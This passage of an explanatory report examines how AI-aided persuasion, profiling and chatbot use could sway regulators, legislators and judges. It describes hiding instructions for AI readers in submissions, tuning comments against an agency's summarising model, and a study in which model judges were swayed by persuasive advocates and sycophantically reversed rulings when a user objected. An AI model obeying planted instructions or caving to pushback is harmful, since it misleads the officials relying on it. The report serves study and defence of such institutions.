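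The law may not cover the cases that prompted it. If Clevinger's denial is true, CiviClick did not use AI to write the Southern California emails, so a ban on AI impersonation would not have covered them. It would not have covered the 2017 form letters either. A ban on submitting comments in someone's name without their permission, by any method, would address the harm better.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, argued that officials could not accurately identify AI comments without invading the privacy of the people who sent them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and strict identity checks would end that. The groups also feared that an agency could avoid an awkward request by declaring that AI had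 sent it.

Identity checks also don't stop campaigns that persuade real people to write. The committee's analysis describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object and then writes the letters and speeches. Its customers are real neighbours with genuine complaints, so a planning office could receive many more objections, none of them fake. The simplest remedy is to judge each objection on its merits and ignore how many people sent it.

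### Letters and calls to legislators

Legislators, unlike regulators, have good reason to count opinions, because constituents can vote them out. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether AI could imitate constituents. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the emails, on subjects such as gun control and taxes, and GPT-3 wrote others based on the students' examples.

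Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters almost as often as to the students', with overall reply rates about two percentage points apart. The rates were similar on gun control, health and education, but GPT-3's was about four points lower on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some legislators spotted mistakes, such as a letter from a "single father" named Rebecca. GPT-3 is now very old, and current models would rarely make that error.

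A reply shows that an office took the letter for a real one, or at least didn't think it worth checking. It doesn't show that the legislator changed position, and staff may have replied without the legislator knowing. Kreps and Kriner also did not tailor the letters to individual legislators, so the experiment did not test whether profiling a legislator makes a letter more effective.

Other experiments have measured decisions. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole worked with a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. Constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators, and the calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. More than a year later,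 the invited mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters.

Both effects on real officials were large, and neither required a prediction about any of the officials. But the callers were real voters, and the research was sound and useful to the mayors. An AI system that imitated the callers well enough might have a similar effect until somebody called back. In 2025, two county commissioners in North Carolina called constituents who appeared to have emailed them in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents had not written the emails, according to Takemura. An office that receives thousands of messages could contact a random sample of the senders, but it would need far more than the five replies that the South Coast district got.

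### GoLaxy's files on American politicians

In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to their account in The New York Times, the company had designed a system to collect people's posts, build psychological profiles and send them tailored messages through convincing fake accounts. The company had files on at least 117 members of Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and on over 2,000 other American politicians and opinion leaders. The documents also described work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

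GoLaxy denied building psychological profiles or a network of fake accounts. The researchers had no evidence that it had carried out a campaign in the United States or changed the vote of any profiled legislator. A file on a member of Congress might contain a detailed account of their fears or little more than a biography and a list of speeches. Like Cambridge Analytica, GoLaxy had customers to impress, so its claims about its abilities are weak evidence that it had them.

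The files are better evidence of intent than the experiments on the public are, because they show that someone thought it worth collecting data on named officials. But in the British trial of chatbots, personal data added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation, and nobody has shown that profiles of legislators add more. Staff also read most of a legislator's messages, so those from a fake account might never reach the legislator.

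### Boards, registers and courts

Many regulators have several members so that nobody can control a decision by influencing just one of them. Suppose five commissioners decide a licence application by majority vote, and each independently has a 50% chance of voting yes. A company finds an argument that raises each commissioner's chance to 55%.

| Members who hear the argument | Chance that the board approves |
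|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 51.9% |
| All five | 59.3% |

If a message makes one member of a five-member board 5 percentage points more likely to vote a certain way, it shifts the board's decision by less than 2 points, because one vote decides the matter only when the other four split evenly. That happens 37.5% of the time if each member votes independently with even odds. If all five hear the message, the shift in the board's decision is nearly double the 5-point effect on a single member. A board therefore protects well against a private approach to one member but poorly against anything that reaches everyone, such as a slanted staff memo or a shared AI tool. Real commissioners influence one another, so the exact figures would differ.

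A company can win a board's vote even more cheaply with promises of money or jobs. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that it can do this by promising more for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive. Suppose approval of a bad licence would leave each of five commissioners worse off by 10, in whatever units they care about. The company secretly promises each one 11 for a decisive yes vote and 1 for any other yes vote. Each commissioner is then better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All five vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the company pays only 5 in total for a decision that leaves the commissioners worse off by 50 before the payments. The company doesn't need to predict how much each commissioner would resist, because it can make the larger promise as high as it likes without having to pay it.

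Dal Bó's scheme is a crime in most countries if the reward is money, and it fails if the company can't see how members voted. But secret votes would conflict with the duty to give reasons, so regulators rely more on disclosure of contacts. At the FCC, for example, companies that lobby commissioners about a pending rule must usually file a public summary of the meeting. Rivals can then answer the argument, which restores some of the competition that makes persuasion less dangerous. The summary wouldn't reveal that the company had used a model to choose the argument, but rivals could rebut it without knowing that. Disclosure rules also miss anyone who pretends to be an ordinary citizen.

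Courts can check an agency more easily when it acts than when it doesn't. A company that dislikes a new rule can ask a court to strike it down for lack of evidence. But the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. Someone who wants to influence a federal regulator and avoid court review therefore does better to encourage delay, or a decision not to act on a violation.

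### Agencies that read and write with AI

Officials increasingly use AI for the work that outsiders want to influence. Schneier and Sanders note on Schneier on Security that a fifth of legislative staff in US states reported using it by the end of 2024. They warn that legislators would give away their own power if they used it mainly to write the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into law. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that Donald Trump's Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to select rules for repeal, and that the federal housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks.

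Outsiders can try to manipulate the AI that an agency uses to summarise public comments. A company can't test a submission on the commissioner, but if it knows which commercial model the agency uses, it can try 1,000 drafts on that model and submit the one that gets the most favourable summary. Because it is using the same model, it can predict the agency's summary almost perfectly. A cruder method is to hide instructions in the submission. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 academic papers with instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, hidden in white or tiny text. The same trick would work on a regulator whose software failed to remove such text.

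An agency can publish the summary next to the comments, so that people whose arguments it left out can object before the decision. Its staff can also read a random sample of the comments themselves. If 400 of 20,000 comments make an argument that the summary omits, a sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. Adding 20,000 machine-written comments that don't make the argument would cut that to 87%, so mass-produced comments can make an argument easier to miss even if nobody counts comments as votes.

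## Experiments and cases involving courts

Litigants in the United States have picked their judges for years, using little more than a list of who sits in which courthouse. Evidence that anyone has used a forecast to change a judge's mind is much harder to find. Judges increasingly use chatbots, and this creates another way to influence rulings, because in the widest test so far every language model that acted as a judge tended to favour the better advocate.

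### Choosing a judge in Texas

Many federal trial courts in the US have divisions with their own courthouses. In some divisions one judge hears nearly all the civil cases, so anyone who files there knows which judge will decide the case.

In November 2022, doctors opposed to abortion sued in Amarillo, Texas, to overturn the federal approval of mifepristone, an abortion drug. They had incorporated their organisation there three months earlier. The judge there, Matthew Kacsmaryk, had worked for a conservative Christian legal group before Donald Trump appointed him. He suspended the approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court put his order on hold two weeks later, and in June 2024 it ruled unanimously that the doctors had no standing to sue.

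Companies have done the same with patents. Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became the only judge in Waco, Texas, in 2018 and publicly encouraged patent owners to file there. By 2021 he was receiving nearly a quarter of all new American patent cases. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that Waco's new patent cases be randomly distributed among 12 judges, and filings fell.

Neither the doctors nor the patent owners needed AI, because both judges' views were well known. A model could help litigants when judges' views are not well known.

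In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, said that when a civil case seeks to block or compel state or federal action, courts should assign it at random across the whole district. Republican senators objected, and within days the Conference said in guidance that the policy did not override each court's legal power to assign its own cases. The judges of the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, then decided not to change how they assigned cases. The two parties' Senate leaders introduced rival bills, but neither passed.

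The Supreme Court reduced the benefit of judge shopping in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. Litigants can still seek broad orders through class actions and some challenges to agency rules. They can also still choose the district, even if it assigns judges at random. If ten of a district's twelve judges are sympathetic, a plaintiff has an 83% chance of getting one of them.

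### What litigation analytics sell

Lex Machina, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law sell lawyers statistics on individual judges. A subscriber can look up how often a judge grants a certain kind of motion, how long the judge takes, and how the opposing law firm has fared in that court. Some products also list the precedents and phrases a judge uses most, so a lawyer can build a brief around them.

A judge's record on one type of motion is often too short to support a confident forecast. If a judge has granted 12 of 20 similar motions, the observed rate is 60%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Comparing that judge with another who granted 9 of 20 would tell a lawyer very little about which of them is more likely to grant the next one.

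Pre/Dicta, a newer company, has advertised 85% accuracy in predicting whether a judge will dismiss a case, using data on the judge, parties and lawyers but not the legal arguments. Without a baseline, this figure doesn't show how much these data improve the predictions.

### France's ban on profiling judges

A 2016 French law required courts to publish their decisions online, and a lawyer, Michaël Benesty, used published rulings to show that some judges rejected far more appeals against expulsion orders than others did. In March 2019 parliament made it a crime to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their actual or supposed professional practices". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

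France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban that month. It accepted parliament's concern that profiling judges could lead to pressure on them and to strategic choices of court that would distort the working of justice. The ban therefore targets two of the ways that predicting judges' behaviour could undermine courts.

Critics object that the ban protects judges from scrutiny. The statistics that help a litigant avoid a hostile judge can also show the public that a judge treats one group unfairly. Researchers may still compare whole courts, but an average can hide one biased judge among nine fair ones. A firm that appears before the same judge every week can still legally learn the judge's habits, while a newcomer cannot buy a database to catch up.

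Random assignment would prevent much of the forum selection while leaving judges' records open to scrutiny. It would not stop someone from using a profile to pressure a judge, so the case for a ban depends largely on how serious that danger is. The American market offers little evidence on this, since the products' main visible use is to prepare ordinary litigation.

### Irrelevant influences on rulings

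Irrelevant numbers can influence a judge's decisions, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German lawyers, most of them junior, roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine chose an average sentence of nearly eight months, compared with just over five months for those who rolled a total of three.

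A litigant can supply an anchor too. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured man. Some judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all denied the request, but this group awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had not seen it. A defendant's lawyer could try this without predicting anything about the particular judge, and the other side could respond with a high figure.

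The best-known study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 Israeli parole rulings. The share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that part of the pattern would appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer. The study is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer could win by arranging a hearing after lunch.

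Spamann and Klöhn avoided this problem by varying the facts of a case at random. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction, including briefs, the trial judgment and an earlier ruling as precedent. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation, and others about one who mocked the tribunal. When the precedent supported conviction, all the judges who read about the unsympathetic defendant upheld the conviction, but only 40% of those who read about the sympathetic one did. Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in *Judge AI*.

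Each version of the case had only about eight judges, who had an hour to make a decision with no real consequences. Still, none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. This is a problem for predicting judges from their published opinions, which may omit what influenced the decision.

Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. When the precedent supported conviction, it forecast 18 votes to convict whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. It missed the effect of sympathy on the judges, which a defence lawyer would want to know about and a decent trial lawyer would probably have guessed. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better.

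### Judges who receive risk scores

Judges already receive algorithmic advice about defendants. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses facts such as age and past convictions to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of these cases.

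Seeing the score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall and had no clear effect on defendants' behaviour. In a further analysis published in 2025, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The study covered one county with few decision-makers, but random assignment makes it unusually good evidence about real rulings.

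*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient to young defendants, whose age raised their scores. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

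An algorithm's recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it contains no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky, found that a recommendation to be lenient made judges more likely to release defendants in borderline cases, probably because following the recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if the defendant commits a crime. Whoever sets the threshold for "low risk" can therefore influence rulings without knowing anything about the judge.

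### Judges who follow the forecast

A forecast of the judge's own ruling could have a similar effect. If a service is right about 70% of rulings that judges make without seeing its forecasts, and judges who see them give way in a fifth of the cases where they would have disagreed, its accuracy rises to

70% + 0.2 × 30% = 76%

The service would seem to have improved, although it had only changed some rulings.

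Pressure from superiors makes judges more likely to conform. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes Chinese software that flags rulings that depart from those in similar cases. A judge whose career depends on superiors has good reason to avoid a warning, while one with secure tenure can ignore it more safely. The results from Dane County suggest that some judges do ignore machine advice. But that advice was about defendants, and there seems to be no comparable trial of forecasts about judges.

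### Forecasts that expose bias

Prediction may also make courts fairer. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. American immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so they lack the independence of federal trial judges. Differences like this are visible only when many decisions are compared, and a government can respond to them with training or clearer rules.

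Forecasts can also serve as a standard for judges' decisions. Posner and Saran cite a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many apparently also considered the seriousness of the crime.

The Virginia results suggest that not every departure from an algorithm is a mistake. A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old with a high risk score may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that youth made the offender less blameworthy. Someone still has to decide whether a judge whose decisions are statistically unusual is wrong.

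### Judges who use chatbots

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The share of the whole sample that had used AI could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of the judges who didn't reply had used it, to about 91%, if all of them had.

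Some judges have left chatbot text in their rulings. A justice of the peace in Oristano, Sardinia, who handles small civil cases, ruled against a company in a judgment that included part of a chatbot's reply. In it, the chatbot offered to write a paragraph in the style of a judgment, "in line with the approach you want to take", according to Niezalezna.pl's *Sędzia korzystał z AI?* (2026), which cites the Italian newspaper Il Messaggero. The company lost its appeal. The appeal court in Cagliari held that the exchange did not prove that the judge had let the chatbot interpret the law, assess the evidence or decide the case.

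The chatbot's wording suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach, which fits the court's conclusion. It also suggests that the chatbot would have written an equally fluent paragraph for the other side. A judge who has to write out reasons can notice that a conclusion does not hold up, and a tool that supplies reasons for any conclusion makes this less likely.

The company has taken the case to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* explains that the parties in a separate dispute from Catania had asked that court to refer the dangers of AI drafting to its most senior panel. In October 2026, the court postponed the Catania case to join it with a related appeal, without taking a position on whether such drafting was lawful. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* reports that a tax ruling in Palermo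 also contained a leftover chatbot message saying it had removed duplications. These cases came to light because somebody forgot to delete a sentence, so they are weak evidence of how often judges use chatbots this way.

### How advocates sway a model that judges

A litigant who knows that a judge consults a language model can write arguments designed to persuade the model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026), of Maynooth University and University College Dublin, measured how much such arguments might change a model's decisions. They used 15 real appeals from the US, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or versions of models then acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

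Each advocate appeared at random on both sides of every case. An advocate's record should therefore be close to 50% if the quality of the argument makes no difference. For two advocates who meet in n cases and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the measure of persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

An advocate who wins 75 of 100 cases against a rival has p = 50/200 = 0.25, the distance from an even record. Across all pairs of advocates, the average p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time.

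The table shows five of the judges. The first column of figures gives the stronger advocate's success rate in each judge's most lopsided pairing. The second gives the share of rulings that changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The last comes from a test in which the models first decided without any argument and then were given only the argument for the opposite result.

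| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate won | Changed when the order changed | Changed after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(The figures are for the versions with more reasoning where there were two, except for GPT-5 nano, which had minimal reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two tests.)

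The other columns show that GPT-5 nano was the least reliable judge, although it looks the most independent in the first. It could not tell good arguments from bad ones when given both, and it was swayed by almost any argument when given only one. A low persuadability score can therefore reflect either a firm view of the law or near-random rulings.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11% of cases when given only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. A judge who objects to a chatbot's first answer may therefore get it to agree simply by objecting.

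Better arguments should sometimes win, and the study had no human judges for comparison, so it doesn't show that the models were easier to persuade than people are. Dr Suttle told Scottish Legal News that judges should be open to persuasion but decide on the law and the facts, not on the advocate's skill. It's unclear how much of the effect came from skill alone. Advocates did slightly better when given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which suggests that legal content mattered as well as style.

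### Whether AI judges follow the law

Posner and Saran's results seem more reassuring. They gave GPT-4o the same war crimes appeal that the federal judges had decided, running each version 25 times. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported conviction, and was about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold it when the precedent did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference. In these respects GPT-4o resembled law students in an earlier version of the experiment.

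In 12 of 14 repeat tests with other models or settings, the results were also closer to the students' than the judges'. But several of the newer models that could read the full documents did respond to sympathy, in one case by being harsher to the sympathetic defendant.

Posner and Saran regard the resemblance to students as a sign that the models judge less well than professional judges, who can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. That conclusion is debatable, because students might be worse at most of a judge's work and still better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. The models' resistance to sympathy is a strength for independence, but it may expose them to another kind of influence. Each run included only one precedent, and GPT-4o tended to follow it, so whoever selected it had some control over the ruling.

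The instructions also had effects that would be hard to foresee. Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account did not make it do so, but its answers did depend on the defendant's character when it was told to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. A company that wanted to slant a model used by judges would have to test its changes carefully, and a company with no such aim could slant it by accident.

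### One model for many judges

Individual judges' biases partly cancel out across a court. Suppose 100 judges decide disputes between landlords and tenants, and each has a bias that shifts the landlord's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, upwards for some judges and downwards for others. If s is the typical size of a judge's bias, n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their biases, the typical bias of the court as a whole is

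√(r × s² + (1 − r) × s² ÷ n)

If the judges' biases are unrelated, r is 0 and the court's overall bias is about 1 point. If every judge follows the same model, r is 1 and the bias is the full 10 points. If r is 0.5, the bias is still about 7 points. Adding judges reduces the bias that comes from their individual differences but not the bias they share.

Court systems may choose their AI tools centrally. South Korea's Supreme Court adopted an AI plan in December 2025 that includes work on sentencing and on assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026) argue that judicial independence and the duty to give reasons should shape the design of such systems from the start, rather than be added later as safeguards.

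One advantage of a shared tool is that researchers can give it thousands of invented cases, swap the landlord and tenant, and measure its bias, which they could never do with 100 busy judges. The tool's maker can then correct the bias everywhere at once. A model with a bias of 2 points might also treat people more equally than 100 judges with biases of 10 points each. These benefits depend on outsiders being able to test the version that judges use.

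### What protects courts

The usual safeguards each work against some kinds of influence and leave others open.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Filing before a chosen judge | Choosing the district, or tailoring a brief once the judge is known |
| Panels of judges | Control of a ruling through one judge | Arguments or tools that sway all the members |
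| Open argument by both sides | Misleading claims that an opponent can answer | What a judge asks a chatbot in private |
| Written reasons | Rulings with no legal basis | Influences that the reasons omit |
| Appeal | Legal errors that the higher court recognises | Errors it shares, and cases that nobody appeals |

Judges on a panel are less able to correct each other's errors if they all rely on the same AI model. If each of three judges has a 20% chance of getting a case wrong and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three instead follow a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority will also be wrong 20% of the time. An appeal court that uses the same model adds little protection.

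Appeal worked in the mifepristone case, where higher courts kept the judge's suspension of the drug's approval from taking effect. But the Supreme Court had to act within two weeks, on a case that drew national attention. Most litigants can't count on an appeal moving that fast, and a tenant who has already lost a home may gain little from winning one a year later.

Written reasons protect courts less if judges omit what influenced them, as the federal judges in the sympathy experiment did, or if a chatbot writes the reasons. In an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. Under that standard, judges could use AI to summarise evidence but not to replace their own reasoning. The standard would be hard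 to enforce because readers usually can't tell whether a judge or a chatbot wrote a paragraph.

A judge who privately asks a model what a contract means has in effect commissioned "an expert report that no party retained or can cross-examine", according to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case about a dog left in a hot car, the majority and the dissent published competing answers from ChatGPT on whether the danger was common knowledge, but by then it was too late for the lawyers to respond. If judges had to disclose such questions and answers before ruling, each side could reword the question and show the judge whether the answer changed.
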